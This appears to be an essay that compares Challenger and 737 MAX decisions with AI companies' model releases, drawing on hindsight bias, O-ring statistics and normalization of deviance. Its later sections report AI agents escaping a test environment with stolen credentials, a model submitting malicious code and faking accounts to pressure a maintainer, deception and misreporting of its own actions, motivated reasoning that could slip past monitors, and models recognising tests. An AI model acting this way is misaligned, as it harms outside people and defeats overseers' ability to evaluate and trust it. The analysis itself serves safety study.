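A bad outcome can still be legitimate evidence of a bad decision. Baron and Hershey use the example of space shuttle accidents, where an outsider who knows nothing else can reasonably suspect that somebody decided badly. The outcome should matter less as the outsider learns what the decision-makers knew, and investigators learned a great deal about that for both Challenger and the 737 MAX.

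### A precaution before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested the kind of judgment that courts and inquiries make. They gave 76 Stanford students nearly identical evidence about a city drawbridge that might trap ice and debris and flood nearby property. An operator to raise the bridge in winter would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the annual chance of a flood was above 10 percent. American negligence law likewise compares the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm multiplied by its probability.

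One group of students acted as a planning committee before any flood, and 24 percent of them chose to hire the operator. The others acted as jurors after a flood, and 57 percent of them held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned about half the jurors about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference, as 56 percent of the jurors who heard them held the city liable, compared with 58 percent of the rest.

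The gap does not prove that the planning committee was right, because people may underrate dangers that have not yet happened, as Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The jurors could have been closer to the truth. Likewise, inquiries into the shuttle and the MAX may have exaggerated how obvious the dangers were, and the people who had thought those dangers remote may still have been too confident.

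### The flights missing from the O-ring chart

For Challenger, anyone can analyse the earlier flights to see what they would have shown. NASA had data on the field-joint rings from 23 of the 24 flights; the hardware from the other was lost at sea. *The Flight of the Space Shuttle Challenger* (Simonoff, 1999) lists the temperature and number of damaged rings for each. Seven flights had damage, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest and warmest of these each had two damaged rings, and the other five had one. Someone looking only at those flights would conclude that temperature made little difference.

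The other 16 flights, all at 66 degrees or above, had no damage. Including them shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of the 19 warmer ones. The engineers needed to know how often damage occurred, and a chart of only the damaged flights could show just how severe it was.

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was about 1 in 250 (35 in 8,855). This figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because it uses the temperature cutoff at which the pattern looks strongest. Still, the Rogers Commission had good reason to conclude that a careful analysis of the flight history would have revealed the link with cold.

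Accounts differ on whether anyone used a chart of the seven damaged flights on the night before the Challenger launch. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley wrote in 1989 that it had played an important role in the discussion. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints their introduction and wonders whether people would have read the chart correctly if the 75-degree flight had damaged one ring instead of two. Simonoff says that two Thiokol employees later supplied a table of the seven flights to illustrate the reasoning in the debate, and that the charts Thiokol actually faxed to NASA were even less informative.

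### What the flight data predicted at 31 degrees

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the chance of an event changes with something else. If *p* is the chance that a particular ring suffers damage and *T* is the temperature of the joint, the fitted equation, as *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data* reproduces it, is

log(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T

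At 53 degrees, the right-hand side is −1.04, which makes *p* about 26 percent. At 31 degrees, the temperature in the forecast, it is 1.50, and *p* is about 82 percent. The two boosters had six of these rings between them, not counting the backups. The standard errors and other diagnostics that Simonoff reports also imply a 95 percent range for each estimate:

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to each ring | 95% range | Expected damaged rings, out of six |
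|---|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3% | 1% to 8% | 0.2 |
| 53°F | 26% | 9% to 56% | 1.6 |
| 31°F | 82% | 16% to 99% | 4.9 |

The range at 31 degrees is wide enough to include both one damaged ring and all six. It also depends on the equation still holding 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, call this an "enormous extrapolation". The flight data alone could not justify it, but Thiokol's laboratory tests gave a physical reason to expect colder rings to seal less well.

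The estimate also depends on how analysts treat the data. Simonoff gets 96 percent at 31 degrees if he leaves out the 75-degree flight, which was unusual because its rings had blow-by but no erosion. A slightly different count of the damage gives 99 percent. Both figures are higher than 82 percent, so the 82 percent estimate does not come from an especially alarming analysis.

Simonoff concludes that, with hindsight, the disaster was "not at all surprising" given the data available at the time. That goes too far, because his model predicts damage, and all seven flights with damaged field-joint rings had landed safely. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31 degrees and about 2 percent at 60 degrees. Even an excellent analysis the night before the launch might therefore have shown that Challenger would probably survive.

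There would still have been a strong argument for waiting. By the reasoning in the drawbridge experiment, postponing the launch until a 60-degree day would have removed a roughly 11 percent chance of losing seven people and an orbiter, in exchange for a delay. The three statisticians knew in hindsight to study cold and the field joints, but Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol had identified both before the launch.

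### The dispute over the engineers' charts

In his 1997 book *Visual Explanations*, Edward Tufte, an expert on statistical graphics, blamed much of the failure on the engineers' presentation, which never showed damage and temperature together for every flight. He drew a chart that did, extended it to the temperature forecast for the launch, and argued that it would have made the danger clear.

Boisjoly, the philosopher Wade Robison and two other colleagues replied in a 2002 paper that Tufte had misunderstood the engineers' case and had assumed they had data that were not available that night. They also accused him of mixing two kinds of temperature, because he plotted past flights by O-ring temperature and the coming launch by forecast air temperature.

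It is easy to confuse ambient temperatures with joint temperatures. Simonoff calls his temperatures "ambient", although they are calculated joint temperatures according to Cherry's reprint. Correcting this mistake would hardly have changed the conclusion, since Thiokol expected the O-rings to be at 29 degrees.

The engineers' point about the data is stronger, because they had only a few hours to prepare and a complete chart required a joint temperature for every earlier flight. But Thiokol had told Marshall in February 1985 that cold made leaks more likely, and nobody at either organisation made the chart in the following 11 months. Tufte's criticism therefore applies more fairly to Thiokol and Marshall as organisations than to the people who prepared the slides that afternoon.

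The engineers' charts had also been enough to persuade Thiokol to recommend against launching. The company reversed its recommendation after Marshall's managers challenged the evidence, partly by pointing to the blow-by at 75 degrees. That was the managers' best argument, and a chart of every flight would have made it much weaker by showing how rare damage was in warm weather, though it might not have changed the decision.

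### Asking people who do not know the outcome

A classroom exercise called Carter Racing comes closer to recreating the decision without hindsight. Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin, who taught organisational behaviour, devised it in the 1980s by disguising the O-ring data as the record of a car-racing team. The team's engine has failed in seven of 24 races, and participants must decide whether to enter an important race on an unusually cold day. They see a chart that plots the failures against temperature but omits the races without failures.

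Teachers who use the exercise commonly report that most groups choose to race and few ask for the missing data. This is good evidence that overlooking the undamaged flights is an ordinary mistake that intelligent people make when they do not know the outcome. However, these are classroom results, and the proportion who race varies with the group and with how the teacher runs the discussion.

The exercise also makes NASA and Thiokol look less culpable than the real evidence does. Its designers give participants the misleading chart, while Thiokol's engineers had a year to look through their own records. Participants also don't get the laboratory results on cold rubber that Thiokol had. A racing team that loses an engine loses money, so it can reasonably accept a risk that would be indefensible with seven people aboard.

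### How much weight the MCAS warnings deserve

Nobody had a series of flights from which to predict an MCAS failure. The warnings before the first crash were scattered through Boeing's emails and meetings. In November 2012 an engineer questioned the hazard rating. In December 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA [angle-of-attack] sensor failures". In June 2016 engineers discussed faulty readings and repeated activations.

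Together, these messages describe much of what happened on the Lion Air flight, but nobody at Boeing is known to have connected them before the crash. Reading them as a single warning is clearly hindsight, because it relies on the crash to show that they belong together.

The 2015 question identified the weakness that made the crashes possible, but its author did not claim that the design was dangerous. It also came three months before Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, so a reassuring answer might have been reasonable for the original system but wrong for the one that went into service.

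It would help to know how many similar questions Boeing's engineers asked about parts that never failed, but no published count seems to exist. The House Transportation Committee collected its records because two aircraft had crashed, and Baron and Hershey observe that people do not usually set up inquiries into decisions that turn out well. Few people now remember Rockwell's warning about ice on Challenger's launch pad, because the ice did not cause the accident.

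Suppose an aircraft has 1,000 design features, two of which could cause a crash, and engineers raise concerns about both of them and 50 others. Only two of the 52 concerns, or about 4 percent, would involve a real danger. A manager who halted the programme over every concern would almost always be halting it over a feature that could not cause a crash.

A safety question can deserve a proper answer even if nobody can tell that it points to a crash. Boeing could have found out what MCAS would do with a false reading instead of relying on one engineer's mistaken assurance that it would shut down. The large number of harmless questions partly excuses Boeing's managers for not foreseeing the crashes, but it excuses them much less for leaving a safety question to an informal exchange of emails.

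### Testing prior knowledge by records and rules

A fairer way to judge what an organisation knew is to check who wrote what, when they wrote it, and what the organisation's own rules required at the time. Records written before the accident can't reflect what people learned from it, and the rules provide a standard that already existed. The test also works for decisions that turned out well. Marshall broke NASA's rules when it failed to report its 1985 launch constraint to Level II, whether or not the next shuttle landed safely.

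| Date | What people wrote down | What the rules required |
|---|---|---|
| December 1982 | NASA's list of critical parts gave loss of the crew as the effect of a joint failure | A waiver, which headquarters signed in March 1983 |
| July 1985 | Marshall's booster manager imposed a launch constraint after a nozzle ring burned through | A report to Level II, which Marshall did not make |
| January 1986 | Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53°F | Evidence from the contractor that the motor was ready; Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch |
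| November 2012 | A Boeing engineer asked about a catastrophic rating | No specific duty to tell the FAA about the slow simulator response |
| December 2015 | A Boeing engineer asked about a single sensor failure | No second sensor, provided the rating stayed below catastrophic |
| August 2017 | Boeing found that its sensor-disagreement alert did not work on most MAXs | A working alert, because the approved design included one |

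The clearest breaches, in July 1985 and August 2017, did not concern the faults that destroyed Challenger and the 737 MAX aircraft. The shuttle's launch constraint covered only the nozzle joint, not the joint that failed, and a working alert on the 737 MAX would not have stopped MCAS. A breach can therefore show that an organisation was careless with warnings without showing that it knew about the danger that caused the disaster.

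Thiokol's own warning of February 1985 is the best evidence that the danger of cold to the field joint was known before the accident. Thiokol identified the right joint and the right condition almost a year in advance, so this evidence does not depend on hindsight. But Thiokol called the condition acceptable in the same document, and NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature. Thiokol and Marshall had recognised that cold was a danger but had badly underestimated it.

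The rules on MCAS were even weaker because they depended on Boeing's hazard rating. Even if an engineer asked the right question about the sensor, the rules required nothing more unless someone also raised the rating. Boeing's compliance is therefore poor evidence that it handled the question well.

An organisation can also do well on this test by writing little down. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, supported Thiokol's first recommendation. Without his testimony, the records of the launch would have made Marshall look more united than it was. Companies that expect investigators to search their emails have a reason to discourage engineers from putting doubts in writing.

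Hindsight matters least in judging the months between the two MAX crashes, because Boeing's safety review board and the FAA's forecast had already described the danger in writing. Officials still had to decide how long airlines could keep flying the aircraft, and the FAA had no documented procedure for deciding when to ground a fleet.

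## The case for applying these precedents to AI companies

AI developers have already made decisions about suspect systems, before any AI disaster on the scale of Challenger or the two MAX crashes. Outsiders can therefore examine those decisions with less hindsight than the ones made in 1986 or 2018. An AI model has little in common with a rocket joint, but the people who approve its release can be in much the same position as managers at Marshall or Boeing. They hear warnings that are hard to quantify, their company loses money or its lead if they delay, and the company is judging its own product.

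### Four mechanisms

Barkett and colleagues make the fullest version of this argument. They add a third case, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and identify four mechanisms behind the disasters: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weakened oversight. They argue that AI companies now show all four at once, and that most of these companies are too young to have the mature procedures that NASA and Boeing had.

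AI companies face production pressure from competition among a handful of developers and from the rivalry between the United States and China. A safety evaluation can delay a release, and red-teaming, in which people attack a model to find its faults, can block one. Barkett and colleagues think companies therefore have a reason to treat safety work as an obstacle. They also think the burden of proof has already shifted to people who urge caution, as it did to Thiokol's engineers.

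Safe releases of AI models can create false assurance, much as the shuttle's safe flights did. A company tests a model on standard sets of tasks, releases it, and sees no catastrophe. People then take this as evidence that both the model and the tests were sound, which makes it harder to argue for stricter tests of the next model. NASA's 24 safe flights were weak evidence, but they were at least flights of the same kind of vehicle. If each new AI model is more capable than the last, the old model's safe release is weaker evidence that the new one is safe. Barkett and colleagues want companies to produce new evidence of safety for every generation of models.

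Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers, product teams and executives work in separate groups, with different information and incentives. A red team can record a problem without power over the release. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open and the operators could not tell what was happening from contradictory instruments, although information that would have helped them existed elsewhere in the system.

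Barkett and colleagues think weakened oversight may be the most advanced of the four. AI developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed, and they employ most of the people with the expertise to check them. Barkett and colleagues compare this to Boeing's part in certifying the MAX. If anything, the comparison understates the problem at AI companies, because Boeing had to satisfy rules someone else had written.

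The proposed remedies include safety staff who can halt a release without being overruled by the managers trying to ship it, written answers to safety objections, and an independent investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board. Models would also be released in stages, each requiring positive evidence of safety. NASA's reviewers normally required such evidence before a launch, but on the night before Challenger launched, Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching was unsafe.

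The evidence for the four mechanisms is uneven. Barkett and colleagues support the claim that the burden of proof has shifted at AI companies with works about what competition might do, such as a 2016 mathematical model of an AI race and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They also write that Boeing's engineers "knew the risks", but the records don't fully support this, because nobody at Boeing is known to have put the separate warnings about MCAS together before the first crash. They acknowledge that, because they chose cases that had ended in disaster, the cases cannot show how often these mechanisms lead to one.

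### Trust in unreliable output, and the lesson of Boeing

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, uses the term "normalization of deviance" more narrowly, to describe how companies come to trust the output of language models. Willison (2025) quotes his essay at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger notes that a model does not always follow its instructions, especially if an attacker has hidden other instructions in the text it reads (prompt injection). Companies still let models act on such text in consequential ways. Usually nothing goes wrong, and they relax or drop human checks because "it worked last time."

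The AI case is closer to Vaughan's cycle than Boeing's history is, because a company can see many uneventful runs before anything goes wrong. Those runs are even less reassuring than the shuttle's safe flights, because every launch put the O-rings under pressure, while an attacker may not have tried yet. Rehberger's argument supports the account in which danger comes to seem normal, though Willison describes "normalization of deviance" more loosely, as ignoring safety protocols. Vaughan's original sense may suit AI better, because a company without a protocol for how far to trust a model cannot be ignoring one.

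The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, used the MAX to argue for binding rules on AI in *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024). It thought Boeing had put profit before safety and that AI companies, whose executives also have their personal legacies at stake, could do the same. Without accusing those executives of indifference, it expected them to take a shortcut to meet a launch date, intending to do so only once, and then to make a habit of it. This account combines outside pressure with danger that comes to seem normal, but the group's remedy concerned oversight. At the time, the US government's AI Safety Institute could not make companies test their models.

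The group wrote that Boeing had pleaded guilty to fraud, but Boeing had only agreed to do so, and a judge later rejected the deal. The group also wrote that Boeing had hidden a design flaw, whereas prosecutors had accused the company more narrowly of hiding how MCAS worked from the officials who decided what training pilots needed. The MAX better supports the group's point about oversight, because the FAA relied on Boeing to identify the systems that needed close attention. An AI company that decides for itself which models are dangerous enough to need thorough testing could leave the same gap in oversight.

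Governments have become more involved since 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the European Union's AI Act. According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026), the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with approval customer by customer, because of security concerns. A request like this is a check, but a weaker one than a certificate that a company must have before it can sell anything.

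### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI has described one of its own bad release decisions in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One of them trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The company believes that together the changes weakened the main training signal that had held sycophancy in check. For much the same reason, the regulators who reviewed the MAX had recommended assessing every change to an aircraft as part of the whole.

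OpenAI's automated tests of the update looked good, and the few users who tried it seemed to like it. The company had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold the update back "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers", and it chose to release it. By Sunday, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. The company began restoring the earlier version on Monday and later called the release "the wrong call".

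OpenAI's testers were in a position similar to Roger Boisjoly's when he could say only that conditions were moving "away from goodness". In both cases, experienced people sensed a fault that the data did not show, and the decision-makers trusted the data. They were also relying on measurements of the wrong thing. Thiokol's managers relied on tests of erosion when the engineers were worried about the cold. OpenAI had measured whether users liked the model's answers, and people tend to like answers that flatter them.

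The testers' warning was much milder than Boisjoly's. Several were mainly concerned about tone and style, none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI does not report that anyone recommended against the release. The episode therefore best supports the account of honest technical error, made worse by a reversed burden of proof. But OpenAI wrote this explanation, and like Marshall's managers after the accident, it had an interest in stressing its good faith.

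OpenAI also disclosed that its launch-blocking safety tests had mostly covered harm by malicious users. It had tested for deception and hallucination (inventing false facts) more to track progress than to stop a release. It promised to treat deception and hallucination as reasons to block a launch in future, even if the evidence was only qualitative and user trials looked good.

### The allegation that OpenAI rushed its tests

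A more serious charge concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a lawsuit filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT accused the company of negligence. They allege in their complaint that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented new versions of its Gemini models. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. In July 2024, it had told The Washington Post that it did not cut corners on safety, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

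If the allegation is true, it is stronger evidence of outside pressure than anything known about the MAX's single sensor, because a rival's announcement would have directly determined how long the tests lasted. It would support the charge of amoral calculation only if executives also thought the missing tests might reveal a serious danger. To link the shorter tests to the death, the parents would need evidence that longer tests would have exposed the behaviour they complain about. Criticism of Boeing for cutting test hours is weaker for lack of similar evidence.

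### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Under the April 2025 version of its main safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, publicly disclose that it is making an adjustment, and judge that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. A footnote in Anthropic's October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy allowed something similar.

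A reasonable argument for such a clause is that one careful company protects few people by withholding its model if anyone can already get help with a dangerous weapon from a rival's. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because a second model that deceives its users or ignores the limits they set adds more danger regardless of what the first one does.

The clause also resembles NASA's waivers, because OpenAI both sets the safeguard and decides whether the conditions for relaxing it have been met, much as Lawrence Mulloy could waive his own launch constraint. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards under the clause, the decision would support the outside-pressure account and also fit Vaughan's theory, because everyone involved could be following an approved procedure. So far, the wording is evidence only that OpenAI has allowed itself to do this.

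AI companies often revise their safety policies, and Barkett and colleagues propose a way to test whether the revisions reflect learning or slipping standards. If companies are learning, revisions should follow new safety findings and should clarify or strengthen the thresholds at which a model needs more protection. Slipping standards should instead produce revisions that follow competitive events, use more permissive language, and further entrench clauses about rivals. They suggest coding each revision by its direction and comparing it with a timeline of incidents and releases. They would also use the public accounts of people who have left AI companies over safety, though dissatisfied people are more likely to leave and to speak out.

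Timing alone would be weak evidence that a rival's release prompted a policy revision. If rivals together release one important model a month on average, at random, there is about a 63 percent chance that at least one release falls in the month before any given revision, even if the two are unrelated. Whether the revision loosens or tightens the policy is better evidence. But people coding the revisions may read vague wording as a concession if they know that a rival had just released a model, so they should not know the dates.

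Events in the summer of 2026 would make a good test of these precedents. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, an AI development hub, to get information they needed for a task (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability under the company's Preparedness Framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

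The rewrite followed two safety findings, which suggests that OpenAI was learning from them. But a company that rewrites its thresholds as a model approaches one of them could also be loosening them to fit the model, as NASA did when O-rings came back burned and it set a limit on acceptable burning. The best evidence against this is OpenAI's safeguards for the model. According to Constantin, the new monitoring had a computing overhead of about 20 percent, which is substantial for a company short of computing power. OpenAI also describes stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use of a model. It released GPT-6 Astra within four weeks of the August warning, and it was still largely OpenAI that judged whether those safeguards were enough.

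### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In tests, the model had sometimes gone further than users had asked and misreported its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the company considered the model's level of deception high and that the model did not check back for further directions.

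Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models the week before. The pause came after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. Training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards."

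OpenAI had a launch date and a model it suspected of misalignment, and it stopped the release without waiting for proof that the model would hurt anyone. NASA's rules were supposed to work the same way. OpenAI also seems to have kept the promise it made after the GPT-4o update, since evidence of deception was now enough to stop a release. The decision reverses the earlier mistake less completely than it appears to, because this time the warning came from test results. If it had come only from a few uneasy testers, they might still have been overruled.

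The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than a delay usually would. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and other industry leaders were already calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Earlier that month, Altman had told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. It was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it had less need to rush out a successor.

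One good decision does not rule out normalization. NASA kept flying with damaged O-rings even as it stopped launches for other technical faults and for high winds. But the decision to shelve the model is strong evidence against the idea that competition leaves an AI company no choice. If another developer released a model after comparable test results, its managers would find it harder to blame their rivals, and it would be more plausible that the release was their own choice.

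### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Less than two weeks after shelving the model, OpenAI was in a public dispute with three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News, but gave no further details of what they had done.

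The researchers disagreed in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in public posts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, an independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

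If the researchers are right, the case supports the account of failed oversight, because an outside investigator can check a company only if the people inside it are free to talk. Boeing's representatives were under a milder form of this restriction, because they had to report their direct conversations with the FAA to Boeing's certification unit. Balesni's explanation would also support the charge that managers knowingly put the company first. If OpenAI is right, the dismissals are an ordinary matter of confidentiality and support none of the accounts, even if the researchers did valuable safety work.

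Thiokol's treatment of Boisjoly and Allan McDonald is a useful but imperfect comparison. Both men had testified about a launch that had killed seven people, and a presidential commission had the records to check what they said. Nobody has accused OpenAI of overruling the three researchers about a particular release, and the company had just held back a model because of its safety tests. The dispute is therefore poor evidence about how OpenAI makes release decisions.

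Three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals, inside and outside the company, had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if the dismissals were justified. Employees who do not know exactly what their colleagues did wrong may decide it is safest to say less to outside investigators, including about the next model they have doubts about.

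## Where the comparison with AI breaks down

A rubber seal, flight-control software and a language model fail in different ways, and the organisations around them work under different rules. Some of these differences make the comparison with Challenger and the MAX overstate the danger of AI releases, while others make it understate the danger. On a few questions, the two cases offer no guidance.

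### Measuring misalignment

There is no agreed way to measure misalignment in an AI system, whereas parts of the shuttle and the 737 MAX could be measured and tested. After a shuttle flight, engineers could take a booster apart and measure a burned O-ring to a thousandth of an inch. After the Lion Air crash, investigators could misalign a sensor on purpose and see whether the standard test caught it.

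In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had released, but said that it could sometimes take concerning actions to get past obstacles and that its greater skill made it better at working around restrictions. "Best-aligned" ranks a model against its predecessors but does not show that it is safe enough. Feynman also had two numbers to compare, while Anthropic expressed the risk in words, as "very low, but higher" than before, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

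An incident in July 2026 shows how much the answer can depend on the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running exercises in which a model had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The researchers had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some safeguards. Willison quotes AISI as finding 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet across 122 attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The attack failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

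AISI researchers then replayed the incident in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). They stopped the record just before the attack, added facts to the model's summary of its work so far, and let it continue. Even with 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 still attacked in all 25 runs. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced the attacks to three runs in 25.

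Other models gave less consistent results. In one comparison, six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that a real person would be harmed. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, often continued the attack in the replay but never tried to deliver malicious code in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios, so a company that had run only those scenarios could have reported a perfect score.

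The precedents therefore make it look too easy for a company to find out what is wrong with a suspect system. The difference is smaller than it first appears, though, because NASA had precise measurements of erosion, while the engineers were worried about cold. AI developers also have the advantage of repeatable tests. NASA had 24 flights to learn from before Challenger's last, whereas AISI could replay the same incident 225 times for each model.

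### Rules that AI developers mostly lack

Investigators could judge the conduct of people at NASA and Boeing against rules that predated the accidents, such as Marshall's duty to report launch constraints. There are far fewer such rules for judging an AI developer. In October 2026 AISI was still setting out which technical practices developers most urgently needed and how it would work with industry to develop them. Even the word "unsanctioned" is imprecise. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet. Attacking a stranger's software project was plainly outside the exercise, but a model that only looked at the project online had broken no clear rule.

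Some of the missing rules have been proposed. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems improving their successors, and slower development overall. Aviation has had versions of risk assessment, testing and auditing for decades.

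This gap makes Vaughan's theory harder to apply. She showed that NASA first treated any burn on an O-ring as a fault and later accepted burns up to a limit. If a developer has never set a limit on deception in its models, nobody can show that it has relaxed one. Barkett and colleagues argue that practices a mature industry would recognise as deviant can become the AI industry's standard.

The precedents understate the problem if they suggest that AI companies mainly need to enforce their existing rules. Even mature rules would not be enough by themselves. Boeing's single-sensor design complied with the rules because Boeing had chosen the wrong hazard rating, and an AI company could make the same mistake when it decides how dangerous a model is.

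### Models that may recognise a test

NASA could have tested its O-ring joint in the cold and trusted that a joint in flight would respond to cold in the same way, because an O-ring's behavior doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. A language model can detect signs that it is being tested, and may then behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

The Institute for Security and Technology notes that Mythos Preview considered whether it was being tested in about 29 percent of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where a false result would matter most. In April 2026 AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor another Claude model, Opus 4.7, spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they had behaved well because they had detected the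 evaluation.

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of awareness that distort results in opposite directions. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may attack more readily than it would in real life, because nothing seems to be at stake, while one that thinks researchers are testing its alignment may attack less. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate of attempted attacks may be higher or lower than its rate in other settings.

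The same problem affects the most encouraging result. Across the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3 percent, and another later Claude model, Opus 5.5, never did. Anthropic credits better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But AISI cannot tell how much of the improvement is due to training, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs.

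A short calculation shows how much this matters. If a model attacks at a true rate *r*, the chance of seeing no attacks in *n* independent runs is

(1 − r)ⁿ

AISI did 300 runs of Opus 5.5. A model that attacked in 1 percent of runs would have only about a 5 percent chance of never attacking in 300, so AISI would probably have caught a model that attacked more often than that. But if the model recognised the test in nine out of ten runs and behaved well in those only for that reason, just 30 runs would be informative, and the same calculation would allow an attack rate of nearly 10 percent. The nine-in-ten figure is invented, and the runs were not fully independent because AISI ran each scenario three times. Even so, a model's awareness of a test can make most runs uninformative without changing the result researchers see.

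Better tests may reduce the problem. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) found in an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, that the models they examined could not reliably distinguish their tests from real use. Researchers have to keep tests this realistic as models improve.

Monitoring a model after its release is another safeguard, but the July incident exposed a weakness in that too. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was fictional, and it gave bad reasons. For example, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though such files are common in real projects. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning". In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company found that its monitor would probably have missed the attack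 because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

Challenger and the 737 MAX suggest that a company willing to test its system properly will learn the truth, which is far too reassuring when the system is an AI model. Lawrence Mulloy said that NASA had "rationalized why it was safe" to fly. Unlike the booster, an AI model may make excuses of its own, which managers would have to see through as well as theirs. AISI first noticed the July incident when its security team spotted unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, which did not depend on believing anything the model wrote.

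### Recovering from a failure

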